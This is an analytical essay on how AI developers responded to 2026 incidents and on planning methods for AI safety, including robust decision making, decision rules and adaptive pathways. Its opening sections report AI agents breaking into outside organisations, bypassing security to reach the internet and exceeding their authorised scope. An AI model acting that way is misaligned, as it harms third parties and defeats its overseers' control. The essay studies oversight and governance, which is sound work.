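Most of the developers' responses in 2026 followed events that no published if-then commitment covered.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an internal model bypassed security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, although the Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised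 scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These cases matter to anyone who thinks later oversight will fail. People discovered a problem that no published trigger had described, they had the authority to stop valuable work, and the work stopped. The lack of a specific plan mattered less than it might have because a pause, like the off switch in the earlier arithmetic, is a useful response to many kinds of surprise.

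The speed of the response is less reassuring. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later. OpenAI's overseers took until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to conclude that the company's own agents had probably carried it out. That was soon enough because the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast may be wrong, but a response that started a week late would be little help against such an attack.

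In 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive". The company's pauses in August and September 2026 were reactive, since each followed an incident.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

By contrast, Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay in November. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off *pretraining* its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

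Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he has changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023 he thought it made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so researchers could not learn much about those dangers from them. He now considers current models an almost endless source of insight and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This value-of-information argument supports waiting only while there is something useful to learn and people are learning it.

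Anthropic has partly explained how it is using the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from expanding capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company is training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the models harder to steal, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic will recover part of the lost time. Scripps News adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models until safety and security measures catch up.

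Amodei also announced a waiting period. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, its staff will wait 14 days before using that model in capabilities research. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human involvement. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt, which gives it a two-week head start.

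How much the wait slows development depends on how much better the new model is at research, since staff can keep using the old one. As a made-up example, suppose that all the research relies on AI and that the new model makes it go 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken a little over nine days with the new one, so it loses less than five days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, it would lose seven days. The rule slows development most when AI contributes most to it, which fits Amodei's comparison with the control rods in a nuclear reactor, but the effect of a 14-day wait is small.

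### Five principles for a law

Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. In June 2026 he had already called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The November essay sets out five principles for American legislation:

1. *Risk assessment.* Developers would assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
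2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of one that was too dangerous.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Independent experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's and check whether it followed its safety practices. Bank supervision is the model for this.
4. *Limits on self-improvement.* Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve its successors, and the regulator could extend the wait.
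5. *Pacing.* The law would either cap the computing power that developers spend on increasing capabilities, or block models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards had improved to match. Amodei prefers the thresholds.

With the same invented speeds as before, a wait of 60 to 90 days would mean losing 20 to 45 days of progress, a much bigger slowdown than Anthropic's own rule would cause.

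The fifth principle, in the form Amodei prefers, is an if-then commitment with legal force. A law would bind competitors too, removing the main excuse for dropping such a promise, but the trigger would still be hard to measure. Pankit Desai, head of the cybersecurity company Sequretek, points out in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that Amodei concedes the necessary measures of capability are still in development. Until they exist, Desai argues, nobody can enforce a block on models above a threshold.

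Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A permanent ban would require less of later overseers than a series of thresholds, but somebody would still have to decide which systems it covered.

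California may act before Congress does. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes the governor's recommendations, which would let the state order a model shut down in an emergency, place major developers under continuing independent evaluation, and cap the computing power they devote to AI that does AI research. These were proposals for a legislature due to return on 7 December. Wiblin thinks that measures against recursive self-improvement must be in place within three to nine months to be certain to work, so even a willing legislature would have very little time.

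### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* within hours of Amodei's essay. It proposes limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human capabilities grow. Altman and Brockman want them even for a perfectly aligned system, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. They also propose a series of capability thresholds, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

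This would tie the pace of AI progress to the state of later oversight, which most contingent plans assume will be good enough. If people failed to keep up, the limit would stay where it was.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. A model that gives each correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and doesn't depend on a test on which models soon reach top scores. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without any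 change in the figure that is supposed to trigger the response.

Altman and Brockman also leave out most of what would make the idea a commitment, including where the first limit would be, who would check that developers respected it, and what would happen if one did not. Altman described the idea as high-level and said its details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei would have the law decide these questions, while OpenAI's essay relies on shared standards and gives governments no specific role.

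### Whether outsiders can check

An announced pause is hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. It also decides what counts as safety research, which its 14-day rule allows, and what counts as capability research, which the rule forbids.

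Anthropic had already disclosed the delay before 30 November. It listed the delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches treats this as a sign that the company was presenting old news as safety leadership. The prospectus is also the best outside evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in it would carry legal risk, as the article acknowledges.

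Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve the verification problem. Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI followed, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. However, thezvi reports that developers have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The promise has been only partly carried out, and this shortfall matters more than most because evaluators would be the people to notice shortfalls elsewhere.

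Legal duties can also produce documents that reveal little. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. A company that takes risk reports seriously can make them very informative, but thezvi doubts that a law could set reporting requirements that are hard for an unwilling company to game.

### What the pauses cost

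Developers have reason to resist even short delays. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period, so a developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in a six-week delay.

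OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei thinks the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. Neither company has published figures that would let outsiders check these claims.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced its November delay, according to WPXI. This is weak evidence that investors welcomed caution, because the shares were also entering international stock indexes that day, which required some funds to buy them. The company also had new products to sell, having released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the delay affected a model that would not have earned anything for some time.

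A pause may now set an AI company back further than one of the same length used to. The research organisation METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic's invitation and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of complete delay gives up as much progress as twelve weeks would have a year before. The pause also does more good because it prevents more unexamined progress, but the company bears the setback while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. This is a reason to expect pauses to become rarer without shared rules, even if executives remain as cautious as they are now.

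### Who decides to stop

A few executives made most of these decisions, or at least had the power to prevent them. Amodei decided to hold back the first Claude, and he announced the delay in 2026. In his essay, he also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but the trigger is a change in the company's beliefs, and no test or date would force anyone to reconsider them. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei would realise in time that he was wrong. Altman and Brockman make a similar promise when they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

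Executives may make such promises sincerely and still not keep them, because they may leave, change their minds, or lose the final say. Anthropic's stock market listing raised about $81 billion and brought in many new shareholders, and Scripps News notes that the company must now balance its safety values against Wall Street's expectations. The next chief executive would not be bound by an essay, and version 3.0 shows that even a formal policy may not constrain the current one for long.

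Concentrated authority allows faster responses. A chief executive can halt a training run the same day, while a committee or legislature might need weeks or years. That speed is valuable when an accident happens inside one company. But concentrated authority also means that one person's error of judgement, or one rival's announcement, can remove several responses at once.

### How to read the record

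Skeptics of contingent plans can point out that the most demanding promise in the table was the one that did not last, because of competition. Supporters can reply that developers stopped work several times in 2026 even though it put them at some disadvantage and their published policies did not require it.

I give the second point considerable weight as evidence about the present. In 2026, people at these companies could still recognise at least some unexpected failures and switch things off, which counts against the claim that later oversight has already failed. It is weaker evidence about harder cases, because a failure that no one noticed would have led to no pause and would not appear in the table. Most of the detected failures also did little lasting damage, so the developers had a chance to learn from them.

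The pauses were also brief, and they worked only because the developer still controlled the system. Stopping a training run does not contain a stolen model or stop a competitor. OpenAI's leaders complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Each of these pauses was one company's decision about its own work, so the record of 2026 offers little guidance for a serious danger that would require several companies to stop at once.

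Written commitments help outsiders judge developers' conduct even when developers break them. Critics could identify exactly what Anthropic had given up in February because its earlier pledge was public. By contrast, outsiders have little basis for judging whether OpenAI's two-week pause in August was long enough, because no published commitment specified what the company had to achieve before resuming.

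## Testing strategies against many futures

Developers' conduct in 2026 is evidence about only the future that happened. A plan may have to work in a world where AI progress is faster, rivals are closer or monitoring is worse. Planners can't observe those worlds in advance, but they can calculate what a plan would achieve in each, given stated assumptions. The best-developed method is *Robust Decision Making*, which researchers at RAND have built up since the 1990s, partly from Dewar's Assumption-Based Planning. Analysts use it to find the futures in which a plan would fail, rather than to predict which future will happen.

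### The procedure

1. State the goals, the options, the uncertain features of the world, and a model that connects them.
2. Generate many futures by varying the uncertain features.
3. Run every option in every future and record the results.
4. Find the combinations of features under which a promising option fails.
5. Revise the option, or invent a new one, and repeat.

Analysts stop revising a strategy when further changes would improve it too little or when they run out of time. They then show the remaining weaknesses to whoever has to decide.

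EleutherAI's simplified model can serve as a small example, with leakage, detection and repair speed as the uncertain features. Suppose the goal is to keep the uncooperative share of AI work below 10%, EleutherAI's threshold for high risk. Let leakage be 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%; detection 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%; and repair speed 0.5, 1.27 or 3. These values are invented, except for 1.27, which is EleutherAI's central estimate. They combine into 48 futures.

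A developer that takes no new measures meets the goal in 20 of the 48 futures. Doubling repair speed raises this to 25, halving leakage raises it to 29, and doing both raises it to 35. Meeting the goal in 35 of them doesn't mean a 73% chance of success, because nobody has claimed that the 48 futures are equally likely.

### Finding where a strategy fails

The combined strategy fails in 13 futures. Each future has only three features, so a person can read the list and see what the failures have in common. When there are 30 features and thousands of futures, analysts need an algorithm. They often use the *Patient Rule Induction Method*, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The method searches for a simple region, or "box", that contains many failures and few successes.

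The search starts with a box that holds all 48 futures, 13 of which (27%) are failures. At each step it tries removing the futures at one end of each feature's range, and this version keeps the cut that raises the failure rate most per future removed. The first cut removes the futures with 2% leakage, which leaves all 13 failures among 36 futures and raises the failure rate to 36%. The second removes the futures with 5% leakage and leaves 12 failures among 24 futures. Two more cuts remove the futures with 90% detection and then those with 70%, which leaves 10 failures among 12 futures.

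The method is called patient because each cut normally removes only a few per cent of the futures, so one bad cut does little harm. Analysts have to decide when to stop cutting. In this case, one more cut would leave a box of six futures that are all failures, but the box would contain fewer than half of the original 13 failures. If they stop before that cut, they can tell a manager something clear enough to act on, which is that the strategy usually fails when leakage is at least 10% and developers detect no more than half of misbehaviour. They can then set aside the failures they have explained and search again. The three failures outside the box all have the slowest repair speed.

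The result suggests revising the strategy so that the developer also ensures it detects at least 70% of misbehaviour in every future. It would then meet the goal in 44 of the 48. The four remaining failures occur in futures that combine the highest leakage with the slowest repair. The model doesn't cover whether anyone could guarantee 70% detection, or at what cost.

A single box describes some kinds of failure poorly. For example, if a plan fails whenever capabilities grow faster than oversight, the failures all lie on one side of a diagonal line. Analysts can handle this by adding the difference between the two growth rates as a feature.

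### The 2003 RAND study

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) gave the first complete demonstration of the approach on a very long-term question. They asked what governments should do now to keep economic growth sustainable through the twenty-first century. They compared policies that speed up *decoupling*, the reduction in pollution per unit of economic output.

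Lempert and colleagues adapted Wonderland, a simple computer model that tracks the economy, population and environment of a rich region and a poor one. It has 43 inputs. Pollution damages the environment once it passes a threshold, and nobody in the model knows where the threshold is until they have crossed it. A later generation of decision-makers then takes over and chooses its own policy. Lempert and colleagues varied how well this generation could detect environmental damage and how much it cared about it. In effect, they treated the quality of later oversight as one of the uncertainties, and anyone testing an AI safety plan could do the same.

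People disagree about what counts as a good century, so the study scored each future in four ways, for either the rich region or the whole world, and with or without the environment. The scale resembles an annual growth rate. On the whole-world measure without the environment, the twentieth century scores 2.1%, and the 1930s and 1940s score less than 1%. A regret of one point is therefore roughly the difference between the actual twentieth century and a century of depression and war like the 1930s and 1940s.

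The researchers began with 16 fixed strategies, each of which sped up decoupling by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region. One, Slight Speed-Up, added one point in both. It looked robust when they scored only income and lifespan in the rich region. When they scored the whole world and included the environment, it did very badly in futures where economies grew faster than decoupling. A much stronger policy worked in those futures but wasted money in futures where the problem largely went away on its own. Using a computer search, the researchers found that each of the 16 failed badly across a wide range of futures on at least one measure.

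Slight Speed-Up also did well in three scenarios that the researchers modelled on those of the Global Scenario Group, which studies sustainable development. But small changes to the assumptions of the worst scenario could make it fail catastrophically. Planners who tested it only against the original three would have missed this and declared it robust. An AI plan tested against only three or four well-written stories about the future could have the same weakness.

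The researchers next tried requiring both regions to meet pollution targets whatever the cost. The strictest version failed when decoupling was about ten times as expensive in the poor region as it had been historically, because meeting the target destroyed that region's economy. Their next strategy, Safety Valve, set the same targets but relaxed them whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of a region's output.

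Safety Valve did well in almost all of the 2,278 futures sampled, with regret above 2 points in only 51. In the worst case the researchers found, pollution grew unchecked and caused waves of epidemics in the poor region, and the later decision-makers cared nothing about human health. Even the best available strategy had dismal results in that future.

The researchers brought in probabilities only at this stage. They identified the strategy that did best on average in the 51 bad futures, and calculated how likely those futures would have to be for that strategy to be a better choice than Safety Valve. Each of the 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, giving them a combined probability of nearly 19%, compared with about 2% if all the futures were equally likely. A group of RAND experts then suggested surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. With a sudden technological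 advance, it failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, and each of those had to be only about five times as likely as each of the others, for a combined probability of about 12%.

Lempert and colleagues offered this as a demonstration and made no recommendations about the environment. The model was too simple to include policies such as education, and RAND staff stood in for the stakeholders. The study shows that the procedure can find weaknesses that a handful of scenarios would miss, but not that organisations make better decisions when they use it. Only a few studies have evaluated that since. Safety Valve, the most robust strategy in the study, is itself a contingent plan, because somebody has to check the costs every year and relax the targets when necessary.

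### Rules for choosing a strategy

When no strategy is best in every future, planners need a rule for choosing one. Let u(i, j) be the score of strategy i in future j. Five rules are common.

- *Expected value.* Multiply each score by the probability pⱼ of that future, add up the results, and choose the strategy with the highest total: maxᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ u(i, j).
- *Maximin.* Find each strategy's worst score and choose the strategy whose worst score is highest: maxᵢ minⱼ u(i, j).
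- *Minimax regret.* Find each strategy's largest regret and choose the strategy for which it is smallest: minᵢ maxⱼ [maxₖ u(k, j) − u(i, j)].
- *Satisficing count.* Set an acceptable score r and choose the strategy that reaches it in the most futures: maxᵢ #{j : u(i, j) ≥ r}.
- *Info-gap robustness.* Start from a best estimate j₀ of the future, and find how far the world could depart from it before a strategy's score fell below r. Choose the strategy that tolerates the largest departure: maxᵢ α(i), where α(i) = max{a : u(i, j) ≥ r for every j within distance a of j₀}.

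In an invented example, strategy A relies on later oversight, B combines several kinds of measures, and C first builds the capacity to halt AI development. The example's four futures range from one in which overseers keep up with AI systems to one in which they can't oversee the systems at all.

| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
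| A: later oversight | 95 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| B: mixed measures | 70 | 60 | 55 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| C: capacity to halt | 50 | 55 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Under maximin, C is the best choice because it has the highest worst score, 45. Under minimax regret, B is the best choice because it never scores more than 25 points below the best strategy in any future, while A falls 40 points short in future 4 and C falls 45 points short in future 1. If the four futures have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, A has the highest expected value, with 75 points against 64 for B and 50 for C.

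The last result depends heavily on the probability of future 1. If that probability is w and the other three futures split the rest equally, A's expected value is 95w + 35(1 − w) and B's is 70w + 50(1 − w). A has the higher expected value only when w is above 37.5%.

The strategy favored by the satisficing count depends on the score planners consider acceptable. If they require 50, B reaches it in three futures and the others in two. If they require only 45, C reaches it in all four. Info-gap robustness gives the same answers here. If future 1 is the estimate and each later future is one step further from it, B stays at or above 50 for two steps, and A and C for one. C stays at or above 45 for all three steps.

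### Weaknesses of the rules

Each of these rules can give strange results. Suppose planners add a fifth future in which every strategy scores 0. All three strategies now have the same worst score, so maximin no longer distinguishes between them. Minimax regret is unaffected, because every strategy has zero regret in that future. But a strategy with low regret isn't necessarily safe, because regret only compares it with the best strategy in the same future. In the worst case for Safety Valve, even a strategy with no regret would have left people worse off.

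Minimax regret has a different problem. Suppose somebody proposes strategy D, an immediate ban, which scores 0 in the first three futures and 90 in the fourth. D has a regret of 95 in future 1, so the rule would never select it. But D raises the best available score in future 4 from 45 to 90, which increases B's largest regret to 55 and leaves C's at 45. The rule now picks C, even though the scores of B and C have not changed. Planners who use regret should check whether their choice depends on an option that nobody would adopt.

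It makes sense for a safety plan to combine rules. Planners could first exclude any strategy that falls below a minimum score in some future, then choose the best of the rest by expected value or regret. A minimum of 30 excludes A, and B then beats C on both expected value and regret. The minimum protects against errors that people can't reverse, and the second step keeps the worst case from deciding everything. This method fails if every strategy falls below the minimum in the same future, and planners then have to look for a new strategy or accept the risk openly.

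### Criticisms of info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed info-gap theory for decisions under severe uncertainty. People have applied it to cracked beams, building design, conservation and finance. Its best-known critic is the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, who calls it "voodoo" decision-making. Sniedovich (2022) continues his long campaign against the theory in *Review 2-2022*, which reviews a chapter Ben-Haim wrote for a 2019 book on deep uncertainty.

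Sniedovich's main objection is that an info-gap analysis starts from a single estimate and works outwards, even though under severe uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong. A strategy might score 90, 40, 90 and 90 in the four futures. With future 1 as the estimate and 50 as the required score, its robustness is zero, because it fails in future 2, the first step outwards. An analyst who looked at the whole range would see that it does very well in three of the four futures.

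He also argues that info-gap robustness is a version of maximin under another name. Ben-Haim replies that he wants to know how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable, rather than to find the worst outcome overall, which could be unboundedly bad. Knowing this margin is useful if the estimate is reasonably good, as when an engineer has measured a beam and wants to allow for error. A planner who wants to know what AI will be like in ten years probably doesn't have a reasonably good estimate, and should search the whole range of futures.

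### Choosing the futures

All of these methods depend on which futures the planners include. Planners can start by listing the conditions the plan depends on, such as how much of a system's reasoning people can read, how long reviewers take, or how far ahead of its rivals the developer is. They then give each important condition a range of values. Eight conditions with three values each give 3⁸, or 6,561, futures, which a laptop can work through quickly if there is a way to score them. For AI safety plans, scoring is usually the harder part, because nobody has a validated model of how safety measures affect outcomes.

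The ranges should include the futures that each side in a dispute considers realistic. Otherwise, critics can dismiss the result by pointing to a case the analysts left out. The analysts should also vary features together, so that in some futures a shared cause, such as competition, breaks several conditions at once.

Models that match the past can still predict very different futures. In a climate policy study published in 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert used a model with 30 uncertain inputs and kept only the futures that reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years. This left 1,611 futures, and their mid-twenty-first-century greenhouse gas emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. For advanced AI, there are far fewer years of history to check a model against.

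The ranking of strategies also depends on how finely planners divide the futures. With equal weights on the four futures in the table, B has the highest average, at 55, and A has 50. Suppose future 1 is split into two versions, with chatbots more popular in one than in the other, and each strategy scores the same in both. With equal weights on all five futures, A now ranks above B, with an average of 59 to B's 58, even though nothing in the world has changed. This is a reason to be suspicious of any claim that a strategy works in "most" futures unless the analysts explain how they drew the sample.

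### What AI forecasts have missed

Planners can learn from past forecasts which features of the future they are likely to get wrong. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote it, published its latest grading of the predictions in February 2026.

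Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. This is a decent result for such a specific scenario, although the graders helped write the scenario. They calculated the 65% figure by giving equal weight to each category of prediction. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected.

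The errors went in both directions. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Participants in a separate survey, run by AI Digest and analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, made similar errors. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, they expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. A plan that allowed only for faster progress than expected, or only for slower, would have missed some of these errors.

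Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI was speeding up AI research much less than they had forecast, which they attributed mainly to having overestimated the speedup at the start. A controlled trial by METR had found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Planners should therefore vary their assumptions about the present as well as about future growth.

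The scenario's most important error for safety planning may be its forecast of the race between AI companies. It put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors, but Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the lead among the top American companies is more like 0 to 2 months. Anthropic's revised promise to pause applies only if the company has a significant lead, so planners who tested that promise only in futures with a lead of 3 to 9 months might have found that it worked.

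*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, missed something similar when it predicted that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the series' major predictions and judges this one clearly wrong, three on track, two open and two too early to call. These are one person's verdicts, but the error affects any plan that depends on a few large developers controlling access to dangerous capabilities, as Google DeepMind's protections against misuse do.

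The error in pace would have changed a plan's dates. At 65% of the predicted speed, the transition to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate is between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The errors about competition and open models could have removed conditions that a plan needs whenever powerful AI arrives. Planners who vary only that arrival date will therefore miss some of the most important futures.

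### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian, who represents uncertainty with probabilities and updates them on evidence, can object that this is unnecessary because expected value already takes account of every future. If planners consider 60% and 20% equally plausible probabilities for future 1, they can use 40% and choose A, which then has an expected value of 59, compared with 58 for B. If they think their model may leave something out, they can lower their confidence.

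This view has mathematical support. Under fairly general conditions, any decision rule that isn't plainly wasteful recommends the same choices as expected value with some set of probabilities, so people who claim to avoid probabilities may only be using them without stating them. In the table, C has the highest expected value only if future 4 has a probability of more than one third. A planner who chooses C by maximin but thinks future 4 is a remote possibility needs to justify that choice. One possible justification is that 5 points is too high a score for a catastrophe, in which case the planner should change the score and recalculate the expected value.

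The objection is convincing for a single planner with stable beliefs, but the definition of deep uncertainty also covers people who can't agree. Suppose one member of a committee gives future 1 a probability of 60%, another gives it 20%, and each divides the rest equally among the other futures. On expected value, the first prefers A by 71 to 62, and the second prefers B by 54 to 47. Averaging their probabilities equally favours A, but giving the first member less than about 44% of the weight favours B. Expected value calculations can't determine how much weight each person deserves.

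Minimax regret doesn't settle the matter either. Applying it across the four futures gives B. But by the first member's estimates, choosing B would lose 9 points, and by the second member's, choosing A would lose 7, so the committee should choose A if it wants to minimise the larger of these losses. The strategy that is most robust across futures may not be the most robust across people's opinions, so planners should say which kind of robustness they mean.

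Testing strategies against many futures leaves the committee with much less to argue about. The choice between A and B depends only on whether the probability of future 1 is above or below 37.5%. If one member thought it was 45% and another 90%, they could agree on A without settling the difference. Lempert and colleagues describe their method as consistent with Bayesian theory but the reverse of ordinary Bayesian practice. They look for a strategy with few weaknesses and then ask how likely those weaknesses would have to be to change the decision, instead of starting by asking experts for dozens of probabilities.

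Some judgements of probability still remain. The RAND researchers discarded as implausible every future in which the population of the rich region in 2050 was below 700 million or above 1.5 billion, which is much the same as giving those futures a probability of zero. Such limits may be reasonable for population, which changes slowly and has a long record. For AI, people who agree on nearly everything else could still disagree about where to set the limits, and a plan may look robust only because the limits are too narrow.

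## Making the contingent steps dependable

Safety Valve's success in the RAND study suggests that a contingent plan can also be a robust strategy, because a plan that changes with circumstances may cope with more futures than a fixed one. This is true only if people make the changes in time, a problem flood planners have studied for decades.

### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for designing such plans. It starts from the *adaptation tipping point*, the conditions under which a measure no longer meets its goal. The date when those conditions arrive is the measure's *sell-by date*, which differs from one future to another. For example, a dike that can cope with 50 cm of sea-level rise lasts 100 years if the sea rises 5 mm a year, but only 50 years if it rises 10 mm a year. A rough estimate of the date is enough,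 such as 50 years, with 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

Planners then draw something like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and the stations show where planners can switch to another measure. In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can choose among four measures, A to D. A and D work for the rest of the century in every future. B lasts about five years, after which planners have to switch. C works for the rest of the century except in one scenario, where they have to switch to another measure. A planner might still choose C if it were cheaper, as long as the switch remained possible.

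The method's signposts and triggers come from an approach related to Assumption-Based Planning. Haasnoot and colleagues add that most measures take time to put in place, so the trigger has to come at least that *lead time* before the sell-by date. Planners also have to decide what to do now to keep later transfers possible.

They tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They estimated that current policy would last about 30 years and that improvements would add about 10. Raising the lake by 1.1 m each spring would provide enough water beyond 2100, but nobody would need to do this before 2080. In the meantime, the government could restrict building in places that would obstruct a higher lake. People with very different views about the role of government could agree on this first step, even though they preferred different later routes.

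This illustration relied largely on expert judgement, and newer modelling soon suggested that current policy might last 50 years instead of 30. The method also needs a numerical target, such as no more than one water shortage in ten years. Policymakers sometimes prefer vague targets, and a safety plan whose goal is that AI "remains under control" would have the same problem, because nobody could say when a measure had stopped meeting that goal.

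### The Thames plan

The best-known adaptive plan protects London from flooding. The city's defences include the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in operation since 1984 that close to keep out storm tides, and 330 km of walls and embankments. When planners began work on the barrier's future in the early 2000s, their central estimate was that extreme water levels would rise by 90 cm by 2100. Their first worst case was 4.2 m, which they later reduced to 2.7 m. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) says that sea level could rise by up to 1.15 m under a high climate scenario.

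The planners worked out how much sea level rise each set of defences could handle, instead of designing for one of these figures. Improving the existing system would be enough for about 2.3 m, while 4.2 m would require a permanent barrage across the river. The routes begin with the same steps and don't separate until the sea has risen by more than 50 cm, so work could start before anyone chose between them.

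The Environment Agency, the public body that leads the plan, monitors indicators such as sea level and the condition of the defences. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency reviews these indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The first full update changed two of the four main deadlines.

| Step | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
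| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the reason was that the barrier was having to close more often, even though the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had anticipated. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, and PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the agency's guidance sets a limit of 50 a year. Higher walls upstream allow the barrier to stay open for more tides. Planners who had watched only the sea level, the most obvious signpost, would have missed the increase in closures.

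The decision about the barrier moved earlier for a different reason. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* attributes the change to the time needed for planning and approval before construction. The agency also raised its estimate of the planning time for downstream defences from 5 years to 10 to 15 years. Underestimating lead times is particularly dangerous for contingent plans, because such a plan can look sound until somebody tries to carry it out.

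Keeping options open also ties up resources. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options and says the agency will need rights to land for all of them until it chooses one, in an area where demand for land is very high.

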